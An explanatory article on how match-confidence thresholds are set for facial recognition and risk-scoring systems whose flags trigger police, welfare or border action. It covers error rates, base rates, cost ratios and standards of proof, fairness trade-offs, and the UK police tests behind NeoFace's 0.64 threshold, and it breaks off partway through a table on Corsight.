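# Who sets the match-confidence threshold when AI output triggers coercive state action

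## What is a match threshold, and what does moving it change?

A match threshold is the score above which a system reports a possible match or raises a flag. Police forces use thresholds when they compare a face with a database of photographs. Welfare agencies use them to pick out claims that look fraudulent, and border services use them to check travellers against lists of people they want to stop. A flag can lead to coercive state action, meaning something a public authority imposes on a person, such as a stop, an arrest, a debt demand, a halted payment or a refused entry.

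The threshold is a setting that whoever runs the system can change without affecting how well the software tells people apart. Lowering it flags more of the people the authority is looking for, but also more people it has no reason to pursue. Raising it flags fewer of both.

### From a photograph to an arrest

In 2023 police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had allegedly tried to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*, an employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance photos of the man through a face recognition program, which returned Robert Dillon as a possible match. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers.

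*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by the US National Academies, describes how software carries out such a search. A detector finds the face, and the software crops and shrinks it, often to a square as small as 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network turns that square into a template, which is a list of numbers. A comparator takes two templates and calculates a similarity score, a number that measures how alike the two faces are. Most search programs repeat the comparison for every photograph in the database and sort the results. If there is a threshold, the program returns only records that score above it. The output is a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches for a person to look through.

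People carried out the remaining steps. A restaurant employee picked Dillon's photo out of a lineup, Jacksonville Beach police got a warrant based on the match and the lineup, and officers arrested him in August 2024. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026) adds that the police left unfavourable facts out of the warrant application, including that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant and that a search of licence-plate cameras had not found Dillon's car nearby. All of this is one side's account, from a lawsuit filed in June 2026, though the authorities have since dropped the charges.

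The lawsuit alleges that the photos of the suspect and of Dillon were "a 93% match", Good Morning America reported. Similarity scores are not probabilities, as the National Academies stress, so this doesn't mean there was a 93% chance that Dillon was the suspect, though most people would read it that way. No standard governs the scores, and developers choose their own scales, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100, 0 to 19,000 or 2 to 3.

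*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US standards institute NIST, compares algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm scores the pair 6,803.72 and another scores it 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because on each algorithm fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. An algorithm from 2014 scores the pair 0.562, which is higher than 0.4118, but does not match the two photographs. Interpreting Dillon's 93% requires knowing how often photos of two different people reach 93 on that product, with images that poor, and how many people's photos the search covered.

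### Two errors, two rates

On this account, Dillon was a false positive, meaning someone who is flagged or matched but is not the person sought or has not done the thing suspected. A false negative is someone the system should have flagged but did not. One search can produce both errors. If the real suspect's photograph was also in the database and nobody picked it out, the police missed him when they settled on Dillon.

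Testers measure the errors with two rates. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are *not* in the database that return someone anyway. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. Improving one without worsening the other requires better software, better photographs or a smaller database.

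The true positive rate is hard to measure outside a laboratory because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past a camera unnoticed. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, guidance from the professional body for police in England and Wales, tells forces to add known people, such as their own officers, to a special list and count how often the system spots them.

Neither rate gives the chance that a particular flag is correct. That figure is called precision, the share of flags or matches that are right, and it depends on a further quantity, the base rate: the share of all people screened who really are what the system is looking for. If *b* is the base rate, *T* the true positive identification rate and *F* the false positive identification rate, then

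$$\text{precision} = \frac{bT}{bT + (1-b)F}$$

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator can swamp the first even though *F* is tiny too.

### An invented camera

Suppose a police force uses live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The camera scans 100,000 people in a day, and 20 of them are on the list. The force can choose between two settings. Setting A finds 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. Setting B has a higher threshold, finds 70%, and wrongly flags 1 in 20,000. The last row of the table is for a camera that is switched off.

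| Setting | Wanted people found | Wanted people missed | Others wrongly flagged | Precision | People classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 | about 100 | about 15% | 99.90% |
| B | 14 | 6 | about 5 | about 74% | 99.99% |
| Switched off | 0 | 20 | 0 | none | 99.98% |

At setting A, an officer who approaches a flagged person has the wrong one more than five times out of six, compared with about one time in four at setting B. Setting A is a realistic example. Its false alert rate is 1 in 1,000 people scanned, the maximum that the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* advises for most scenarios.

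Moving from A to B means about 95 fewer people are wrongly flagged and 4 more wanted people are missed. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a false positive is judged to be relative to a false negative. This is called the cost ratio, and testing cannot determine it.

Precision depends on the base rate as much as on the setting. If 200 of the 100,000 passers-by are wanted, setting A produces 180 right alerts and still about 100 wrong ones, for a precision of about 64%. If only 2 are wanted, it produces about 2 right alerts and 100 wrong ones, and precision falls below 2%. The software and the threshold are the same in both cases, so a force that reports good precision on one street has not shown that it will get similar precision on the next.

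### Why "99% accurate" says little

The last column of the table shows what many people would call accuracy, and it is close to useless here. The switched-off camera gets 99.98% of people right, more than setting A, because it flags nobody and nearly everyone is innocent.

In a more demanding sense, "99% accurate" could mean that the system flags 99% of wanted people and ignores 99% of everyone else. On the invented street, that would produce about 20 correct alerts and 1,000 wrong ones, so roughly one alert in fifty would be correct.

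An accuracy figure may also describe only searches for people who are in the database. The National Academies report that, with the leading algorithms of 2023, 99.9% of searches of a 12-million-person mugshot database return the correct entry. The photographs were taken under mostly ideal conditions, and the figure doesn't cover searches for people who have never had a mugshot taken. According to the same review, such people are the main source of false matches.

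*Biometric Face Recognition* (2020), a primer for policymakers by the FedID community of US developers and operators of identity systems, says that no single number can answer the question "How accurate is it?" Quoting one error rate without the other at the same threshold doesn't help either, because a vendor could advertise almost any false positive rate by raising the threshold until the system hardly ever returned a match.

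Using different denominators causes similar confusion. The UK Parliament's science office, POST, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in London in 2024–25 were true, and that the false positive rate was 0.0003%. The ten false alerts are about 0.5% of all alerts, but 0.0003% of the far larger number of faces scanned. Both percentages are valid, but the 0.5% figure is the one that matters to a person who has just been stopped.

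### One claimed identity, or millions of possible ones

A phone that unlocks for its owner's face makes one comparison, to check that the person is who they claim to be. This is called verification, or one-to-one matching. A police search is identification, or one-to-many matching. There is no claimed identity to check, so the system compares the face with every record it holds. Each record adds another chance that a stranger will look similar enough to match.

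The arithmetic is short. Call the false match rate, *FMR*, the chance that photos of two different people score above the threshold in a single comparison. A search of *N* strangers' photographs comes back clean only if all *N* comparisons stay below the threshold. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* therefore gives the false positive identification rate, *FPIR*, as

$$FPIR = 1 - (1 - FMR)^N \approx N \times FMR$$

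where the approximation holds as long as the product is well below 1. At a fixed threshold, ten times as many photographs means about ten times as many false positives.

Grother gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats. Its threshold allows one false match per million comparisons, which is about the rate Apple claims for unlocking a phone with Face ID. Each honest visitor is compared with all 500 cheats, so the chance of a false match is 500 in a million, or 1 in 2,000. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino would confront about five innocent people daily.

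At the same threshold, with a false match rate of one in a million, a search of a database of 12 million will produce 12 false matches on average. Practically every search for someone who is not in the database will return somebody. For only one such search in a hundred to return a false match, the false match rate would have to be about one in 1.2 billion.

The highest score any stranger achieves rises only slowly as the database grows. The National Academies compare this to height, since the tallest person in a crowd of 10,000 is only a little taller than the tallest in a crowd of 1,000. An owner can usually hold the false positive rate steady by raising the threshold slightly, though the system will then miss some more true matches. According to NIST, a significant minority of algorithms do not search by simple repeated comparison, and some of these keep the rate roughly constant whatever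 the size of the database. Identical twins are the exception, because they score so high against each other that a threshold strict enough to separate them would make the system miss nearly everyone else.

The false match rate is an average, and the rate can differ between groups at the same threshold. In another of Grother's invented examples, a database holds 20,000 people from one group, whose members falsely match each other once in 100,000 comparisons, and 80,000 from another, whose rate is one in 10 million. With a single threshold for everybody, 1,000 searches of the database for people who aren't in it would produce about 200 false positives if those people were from the first group and about 8 if they were from the second. Most real algorithms have higher false positive rates for women than for men, and many have higher rates for African and East Asian faces.

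### Three ways to impose a cut-off

So far the threshold has been a fixed score, and a search returns only the candidates who score above it. Live cameras work this way. The number of results can vary, and a search can return nothing, which is the best possible outcome for an innocent person. But the threshold can also be lowered after a search. Grother sketches a procedure associated with the company Clearview AI in which a first search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing and the investigator can then lower it to 42, which returns two leads, even though the evidence against those two people is no stronger than before.

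Another way is to fix the length of the candidate list. The system returns a set number of the most similar faces, such as eight or fifty, however dissimilar they are. This is usual in US criminal investigations, particularly in retrospective facial recognition, which searches a stored image of an unknown person after an event. In effect the threshold is zero. The software's false positive identification rate is then 100%, as the National Academies note, because every search for someone who is not in the database returns a full list of wrong people. Avoiding a misidentification in those searches depends on the reviewer being willing to reject every candidate.

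Working this way can help when an image is blurred, because the right person may score no higher than a stranger and a strict threshold would exclude both. Many products nevertheless let an agency set both the number of top matches to return and a minimum score for entering the list. The UK's National Physical Laboratory describes these two settings in its tests of a British police system (NPL, 2025). With both, an agency can cap the length of the list and still allow it to come back empty.

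Researchers are also trying to detect directly when the person in a picture is not in the database. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) uses the fact that databases often hold several photographs of the same person. If the top result is the person in the picture, that person's other photographs should also rank high. If they are scattered far down the list, the top result is probably a lookalike. A classifier trained on those ranks worked across four matching programs, including on blurred and low-resolution images. It could give a reviewer a reason to stop that a list of faces alone does not provide.

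The remaining kind is a capacity cut-off, set by how many cases staff can handle. Suppose a welfare agency's software scores 40,000 claims a month for risk of fraud, and its investigators have time for 400. They take the 400 with the highest scores, so the score of the 400th claim becomes the threshold, although nobody chose it and it changes every month. If the agency hires more investigators, people with lower scores are investigated too. With the same staff, it would still open 400 cases if fraud doubled or stopped altogether, and in the second case everyone investigated would be innocent.

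## Why is choosing a threshold a value judgement?

Testing cannot determine how much weight to give each kind of harm, so somebody has to make that judgement. A short calculation then turns the ratio of those weights into a threshold.

### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that a flag is correct. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of acting against the wrong person and $C_{FN}$ the cost of leaving the right person alone, where "cost" means harm of any kind, compared with getting the decision right. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, because it does harm only if the flag is wrong. Not acting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. The authority should act when the first is no greater than the second:

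$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The threshold depends only on how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. If a false positive is *k* times as bad, the authority should act once *p*, the probability that the match is correct, reaches *k*/(*k*+1). *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives machine-learning engineers the general form of this rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

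The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the probability of guilt needed to convict is 10/11, or about 0.91. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, notes that someone who finds a wrongful conviction nineteen times as regrettable as a wrongful acquittal may want 95% certainty.

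Other parts of the justice system can use ratios that treat a missed offender as the worse error. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend, cites estimates that missing a future offender is 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly labelling somebody high risk.

| A false positive is… | Probability needed before acting |
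|---|---|
| 100 times as bad as a false negative | 99% |
| 19 times as bad | 95% |
| 10 times as bad | 91% |
| equally bad | 50% |
| 2.6 times *less* bad | 28% |
| 15 times *less* bad | 6% |

The same defendant could face both kinds of ratio. A 6% chance of reoffending might count as high risk at the bail hearing, while a 90% chance of guilt would not be enough to convict at trial.

The threshold also depends on what officials do with a flag. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives a fuller version of the rule, with a value for each of the four possible outcomes. In its example of detention before trial, detention harms guilty and innocent people alike, and the threshold becomes the harm of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, a court should detain anyone with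 at least a 50% chance of committing one. By the same reasoning, a face match that leads to a polite question needs a lower threshold than one that leads to an arrest.

### Standards of proof as thresholds

In 1968, the law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes on his article, *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, give the rule above in different notation, as $P > 1/(1 + D_g/D_i)$, where $D_g$ is the "disutility" of acquitting a guilty person and $D_i$ is that of convicting an innocent one.

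Two years later the idea appeared in a US Supreme Court case, *In re Winship*. A New York judge had found it more likely than not that a 12-year-old stole $112 from a pocketbook. The state's juvenile law required no more than that, but the judge was not convinced beyond reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Harlan, who agreed with the majority and cited Kaplan, wrote that the choice of standard reflects an assessment of "the comparative social costs of erroneous factual determinations".

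Harlan reasoned that a private lawsuit over money needs only a balance of probabilities (the 50% row of the table), because a mistake in either direction is about equally serious. A criminal trial needs much stronger proof, because society regards convicting an innocent person as far worse than freeing a guilty one. Deportation lies between the two. The Court had already ruled that the government must prove its case for deportation by "clear, unequivocal, and convincing evidence", since the person could suffer a drastic loss.

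Harlan conceded that these phrases are imprecise. Courts have avoided attaching numbers to them, but they do set the standard in advance for a whole class of cases. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) quotes a 1982 decision in which the Supreme Court said it had never approved choosing the standard case by case, because both sides must know at the outset how the risk of error falls. A software threshold also applies one standard to everybody in advance, but the people subject to it often don't know what it is.

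Requiring 91% certainty to convict treats a wrongful conviction as about ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, but it does not mean that ten guilty people will go free for each innocent person convicted. Suppose that 900 defendants each have a 95% chance of being guilty and another 100 each have a 5% chance. A jury that applies the 91% standard perfectly will convict the 900, of whom about 45 are innocent, and acquit the 100, of whom about 5 are guilty. That is nine wrongful convictions for every wrongful acquittal. As *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* explains, the standard can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell. An agency that reports few false positives per false negative has therefore not shown that it considers a false positive proportionately worse.

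Blackstone's ratio has critics too. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) finds none of the usual defences of it fully persuasive. Criminal Legal News reports on national surveys of more than 10,000 people in which Americans rated wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals as equally bad. Taken literally, that would let a jury convict on a 51% probability of guilt. Few respondents would probably accept this, which is a reason to show people what a ratio implies before relying on their answers.

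### Reading values off a setting

One can also use the rule in reverse, to calculate the values that would justify a given setting. In the earlier camera example, the lower threshold, setting A, produced about 95 more false alerts than setting B and found 4 more wanted people, or about 24 false alerts for each extra person found. Anyone who prefers A is therefore treating a missed wanted person as at least about 24 times as bad as a wrongly flagged passer-by, while preferring B implies a ratio no higher than that.

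The calculation covers only the people affected by the change. Threshold A flags about 99 people that B would not, and 4 of them are wanted, so each has about a 4% chance of being the right person. A's overall precision is higher, about 15%, because it includes the 14 wanted people B would have found anyway. An authority that justifies a low threshold by quoting its average precision obscures how weak the additional flags are, though only those flags are in dispute.

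Someone can prefer A and still accept Blackstone's ratio, because a short stop does much less harm than a prison sentence. If missing a guilty person is equally bad in both cases, the two ratios are consistent for anyone who thinks a wrongful conviction is at least 240 times as bad as a wrongful stop. Many people might well think so, but they would have to reconsider if the stops regularly turned into arrests.

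A capacity cut-off also implies a judgement about how bad one error is relative to the other. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves that detaining a fixed number of the riskiest people is equivalent to giving the harm of each detention a fixed weight relative to the benefit of preventing a crime, and that this weight equals the risk of the last person detained. The same reasoning applies to the welfare agency that investigates the 400 highest-scoring claims each month. If the 400th claimant has a 30% chance of having committed fraud, the agency is acting as if investigating an honest claimant were 30/70, or about 0.43 times, as bad as missing a fraud. If fraud then becomes rarer and the 400th claimant's chance falls to 3%, the implied ratio falls to about 0.03. The agency is now giving the harm to honest claimants one-fourteenth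 of the weight it did before, even though nobody there has changed their mind about how bad that harm is.

These calculations give the values that would make a setting reasonable, but they don't prove that anyone held those values. A police force that kept the manufacturer's default may never have examined the trade-off, and may not have been able to, because false negatives are hard to count outside a laboratory. The people flagged bear the consequences whether or not the force held those values, and an official who finds the implied ratio indefensible has a reason to change the setting.

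### Can engineers leave the values to somebody else?

Philosophers of science debated this question in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner argues that, for ethical reasons, we should demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

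Statisticians usually use a few conventional levels of significance, such as 5% and 1%. According to a textbook Rudner quotes, there is "nothing sacred" about these levels, and they became customary without rigid theoretical justification. A default threshold in a matching product can arise the same way.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, answers that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose a laboratory has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The probability that the batch is safe might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too low for inoculating children. Declaring the batch safe or unsafe would then give either the vet or the doctor the wrong answer, but if the laboratory reports the probability, each can apply the standard that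 suits the patient.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report that the probability is *p*, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that it is *p*, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey denies that scientists need to accept that hypothesis either, but admits that Rudner's objection is a serious difficulty for his position, as is the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability.

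Whether or not Jeffrey's defence works for science, it fails for a system that outputs only "match" or "no match", because such a system has already accepted or rejected the hypothesis that two photographs show the same person. The officer can't recover the probability behind the result, so a borderline match looks the same as an overwhelming one. The same threshold also has to serve every use, whether the officer wants to ask someone's name or apply for an arrest warrant. This is the problem Jeffrey illustrated with the monkeys and the children. He allowed that a scientist could instead make a separate decision for each application. For software, that would mean a separate threshold for each kind of action, and whoever set those thresholds would still be weighing the harms.

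Displaying a similarity score would not restore the defence, because Jeffrey's division of labour needs a probability and a similarity score isn't one. Even with a real probability, the value judgement would still have to be made, but by the agency. That may well be the best place for it, provided the agency knows it has a judgement to make.

Later philosophers have defended Rudner's conclusion. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault the original argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes how philosophers tried to keep values out of at least the justification of scientific claims, but could not exclude them completely. Douglas's work on inductive risk,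 the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, extends the point from the final verdict to earlier choices, such as how to classify ambiguous evidence. Builders of a fraud model make such a choice when they decide whether to label a claimant's honest mistake as fraud in the training data.

A reported probability can therefore already contain value judgements. These are easier to deal with than the threshold, because an auditor can compare predicted probabilities with outcomes and catch many of the errors, unless the records used for the comparison share the fault. An auditor cannot use the same comparison to show that a cost ratio is wrong.

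### Rights, victims and raw scores

Some people deny that wrongs to innocent people can be traded for benefits to others. *n Guilty Men*, a survey of the history of Blackstone's ratio, cites the command in Exodus, "the innocent and righteous slay thou not", which one can read as putting an infinite value on the innocent. In the decision rule, an infinite cost ratio gives a threshold of 100%. Since evidence never provides 100% certainty, a state that adopted this threshold could never punish anybody. The philosopher Larry Laudan is at the other extreme. As Findley (2018) describes his view, the main purpose of criminal justice is to minimise harm, whoever inflicts it.

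Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, raises an objection that doesn't require infinite values. A juror who puts a defendant's guilt at 0.95 and convicts openly admits a measurable doubt, and Tribe thinks this could undermine the principle that juries convict only when they have no real doubt. On this view, the presumption of innocence is a commitment about how to treat people, and is compatible with believing that most defendants are guilty. However, Tribe was objecting to numbers in the courtroom, and expected a lawmaker designing standards for the whole system, rather than a juror, to use a model like Kaplan's. Setting a threshold for thousands of searches is much closer to the lawmaker's job.

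The rights objection does limit what the rule can justify. If the benefit of seeming to solve a crime were large enough, the rule alone could justify punishing someone known to be innocent. Hardly anyone accepts that, so the rule needs limits that come from outside it. An authority might, for example, refuse to arrest anyone on a match alone, whatever the score, and use the cost ratio only to decide which matches to investigate further.

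A single cost ratio also adds up harms to different people. The passer-by who gets stopped is usually not the person whom a missed suspect would have hurt. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that in some settings the costs and benefits stay largely within one community, since most victims of violent crime know the offender. If so, and if the costs are similar for everyone, the threshold that is best overall is also best for each community. That argument doesn't apply where one neighbourhood bears most of the stops and another gets most of the protection. They also note that a bank's ideal lending threshold can differ from society's. A police force that gets credit for arrests, or a welfare agency that gets credit for savings, may likewise prefer a lower threshold than the public would.

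The most practical objection is that the rule needs a probability, but the software produces a score. Scores are calibrated if, among cases scored 0.7, about 70% turn out to be positive. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) tested the rule on predictions of whether electricity grids would stay stable. A cost-based threshold reduced risk when the scores were calibrated, but risk was high when they were not, especially if one type of error was much worse than the other, as is often true in coercive uses of AI.

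Calibration also depends on the base rate, *b*. Call the likelihood ratio, *LR*, the number of times more likely a given score is for a wanted person than for anyone else. Bayes' theorem turns the decision rule into

$$LR \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}} \times \frac{1-b}{b}$$

Suppose stopping an innocent person is judged as bad as missing a wanted one. On a street where 20 of 100,000 passers-by are wanted, an officer should then act only on scores that are about 5,000 times likelier for a wanted person than for an innocent one. On a street with 200 wanted people among 100,000, a ratio of about 500 is enough. A force that uses the same score threshold on both streets is in effect giving a wrongful stop, relative to a missed wanted person, a tenth of the weight on the first street that it has on the second. To weigh the two errors the same way everywhere, the force would have to estimate the proportion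 of wanted people wherever it set up the camera.

### One threshold, unequal errors

A perfectly calibrated score can wrongly flag one group more often than another, even when the same threshold applies to everybody. Suppose an agency investigates every claim with at least a 50% chance of being fraudulent, and claimants come from two groups of 1,000 people each. The software can sort them only into people with a 60% chance of fraud and people with a 20% chance.

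| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% chance (all flagged) | 500 | 200 |
| People with a 20% chance (none flagged) | 500 | 800 |
| Base rate of fraud | 40% | 28% |
| Precision of flags | 60% | 60% |
| Honest people flagged | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |
| Fraudulent claimants missed | 100 of 400 (25%) | 160 of 280 (57%) |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, but an honest member of group 1 is three times as likely to get one because more of group 1 lies above the threshold. Equal base rates would not guarantee equal error rates, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues show, because errors also depend on how risk is spread within each group. If everyone in a third group had a 40% risk, its base rate would match group 1's, but the agency would flag none of its members.

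Chouldechova puts the constraint in one equation. In the notation of the precision formula, where *F* is the share of innocent people flagged and *T* the share of guilty people flagged,

$$F = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times T$$

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, *F* and *T* cannot both be equal across the groups.

COMPAS is a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct, because the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and equally accurate high-risk ratings therefore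 required different error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result about scores before anyone applies a threshold. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score across groups for people who will reoffend, and the same average score across groups for people who won't. Scores can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate, and can come close only if one of those cases nearly holds. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software.

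The result doesn't determine which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one. An authority can still equalise a single error rate by using a different threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects of doing so in Broward County if courts detained 30% of defendants. With one threshold for everyone, courts would detain 32% of the black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime and 14% of the white ones. Equalising those rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and about 14% of the people detained would be lower-risk defendants whom courts would have released under the single threshold.

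Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a single threshold on accurate risk estimates is usually the better starting point, and that the impossibility theorems mostly show conflicts between flawed definitions of fairness. Their case is strong if the estimates are accurate. But the Broward County figures count arrests, and if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, both the base rates and the apparent trade-off between fairness and public safety are distorted. Calibration doesn't prevent this, or deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who detains anyone with a risk above 30%, in a place where black and white defendants both reoffend 20% of the time. The official sorts black defendants into low, average and high risk, but ignores the same information about white defendants and scores them all at 20%. Every score is calibrated and the threshold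 is the same for everyone, yet no white defendant is detained.

Applying the same raw-score threshold to everyone can also mean holding groups to different standards of evidence. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so detaining everyone who scored seven would have held women to a harsher standard. Face matching has the same problem where false match rates differ between groups. The theorems don't make the gap in false match rates unavoidable, because software that distinguishes people better could narrow it. Until then, an agency that wants equal protection from false matches can raise the threshold for the affected group or for everybody. Raising it only for one group would invite a constitutional challenge in the United States if the group were racial. Raising it for everybody would mean missing more of the people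 the agency is looking for.

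## Who sets the threshold for police cameras that scan crowds?

British police forces choose their own thresholds for live facial recognition, and a senior officer approves the number. Several other parties influence the choice. The supplier sets a default, the National Physical Laboratory measures the errors at each setting, the College of Policing publishes a limit on false alerts, and a national scientific adviser helps forces interpret the results. POST notes that no primary legislation deals specifically with facial recognition. In mid-2024, no formal policy required a particular threshold either, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*.

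London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police both use NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC. The Met used NEC's default threshold of 0.6 until July 2024, when it raised the threshold to 0.64, although POST gives 0.6 as the threshold behind the Met's 2024–25 results. Biometric Update reported that South Wales usually used 0.62 in mid-2024. South Wales now uses 0.64, and an officer who wants to go lower must write down why. A Met director has suggested that lower settings might suit an emergency such as a terrorist attack.

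Essex Police uses a threshold of 55 on software from another company, Corsight, whose scale runs to 100 and is easy to confuse with NEC's. Essex once said it would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat ethnic groups equally, but that figure came from a test of NEC's product, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

### The test behind 0.64

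*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes that test, which the National Physical Laboratory ran for the Met and South Wales Police. In the summer of 2022, the laboratory had 405 people, mostly extras from acting agencies plus some police cadets, walk repeatedly past working police cameras on four days in central London and one in Cardiff. It replayed the saved video through NeoFace, using a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs of other people to count false alerts and adding the walkers' own photographs to count correct ones. Each count covered about 4,000 walks past the cameras.

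No police force had ever used a watchlist nearly that long. The laboratory used it to produce enough errors to analyse, then scaled the false alert rate down in proportion to the length of a realistic list.

| NeoFace threshold | Watchlisted people recognised | False alert rate, 178,000 images | Expected rate, 10,000 images | Expected rate, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 0.007% |
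| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 0.003% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 0.002% |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% | 0.002% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | under 0.001% |
| 0.64 | 79% | none seen | under 0.004% | under 0.001% |

On these figures, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 means missing another 6 of every 100 watchlisted people who walk past. With a watchlist of 10,000 and a crowd of 35,000, roughly that of a busy day on Oxford Street, it avoids about four or five false alerts.

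Settings other than the threshold also matter. When the laboratory let the software accept faces that were less clear or less square to the camera, recognition at a threshold of 0.60 rose from 85% to 89%. With the threshold lowered to 0.58 instead, the software recognised slightly fewer people than this and produced more false alerts. A force can relax the face-quality settings only so far, because the software has to process faces fast enough to keep up with a live crowd.

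Mansfield counts a threshold as equitable if it meets any one of three criteria: performance does not vary between groups, the variation is not statistically significant, or it makes virtually no difference in practice. NeoFace was not equitable at 0.56, where it wrongly flagged 33 people, 22 of whom were Black, although Black walkers accounted for only 29% of the walks. At 0.60 the differences were not statistically significant, and at 0.64 there were no false alerts. Mansfield recommended 0.6 or above where operationally possible.

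The significance criterion is weak because almost any system would pass a small enough test. With the looser detection settings, NeoFace at 0.60 wrongly flagged seven people, none of them white, though white people made 45% of the walks. Seven cases are too few to show whether the system is fair.

Errors can still occur above 0.64. About 400 people produced the 4,000 walks, so the test could easily have included no rare lookalikes, and in Mansfield's separate tests on still photographs, a comparison of two different people scored 0.653. The Home Office's Immigration Enforcement nevertheless requires a minimum above 0.64 for its own live cameras, on the grounds that the test detected no bias there and that police forces use it.

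### Where does 1 in 1,000 come from?

The College of Policing sets a ceiling of 1 false alert per 1,000 people, and the only basis it gives is "operational experience to date". It does not specify whose experience. The College first published the guidance in March 2022, before the NEC walking tests began.

The College's figure may come from the performance of older software. Mansfield reports that earlier versions of NeoFace recognised about 72% of people on watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images and wrongly flagged about 1 in 1,000 other people. If that is the source, the figure reflects what an outdated product could achieve, not a decision about how many mistaken alerts the public should have to tolerate.

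The College leaves the acceptable number of false alerts to the senior responsible officer in each force. It also warns against aiming for a high recognition rate, because staff might be unable to manage the extra false alerts. But others have treated the figure as more binding, and Essex's equality assessment calls it "the national and legal requirement".

The ceiling is extremely loose for current software. By February 2026, Essex's cameras had scanned 2,586,230 faces and produced 350 correct alerts and four false ones. At the ceiling of 1 in 1,000, they would have produced about 2,600 false alerts, roughly seven in every eight alerts.

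The ceiling also does not vary with the size of the watchlist. The College advises that the number of false alerts depends greatly on how many people pass the camera and "to a lesser extent" on the size of the list. But at a fixed threshold, doubling either one doubles the false alerts.

### The same walkers, with Essex's software

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reused the 2022 video, with 401 of the walkers and about 180,000 custody photographs.

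| Corsight threshold | Watchlisted people recognised | False alert rate, 180,000 images | Expected rate, 18,000 images | Expected rate, 1,800 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 0.12% | 0.012% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 0.052% | 0.005% |
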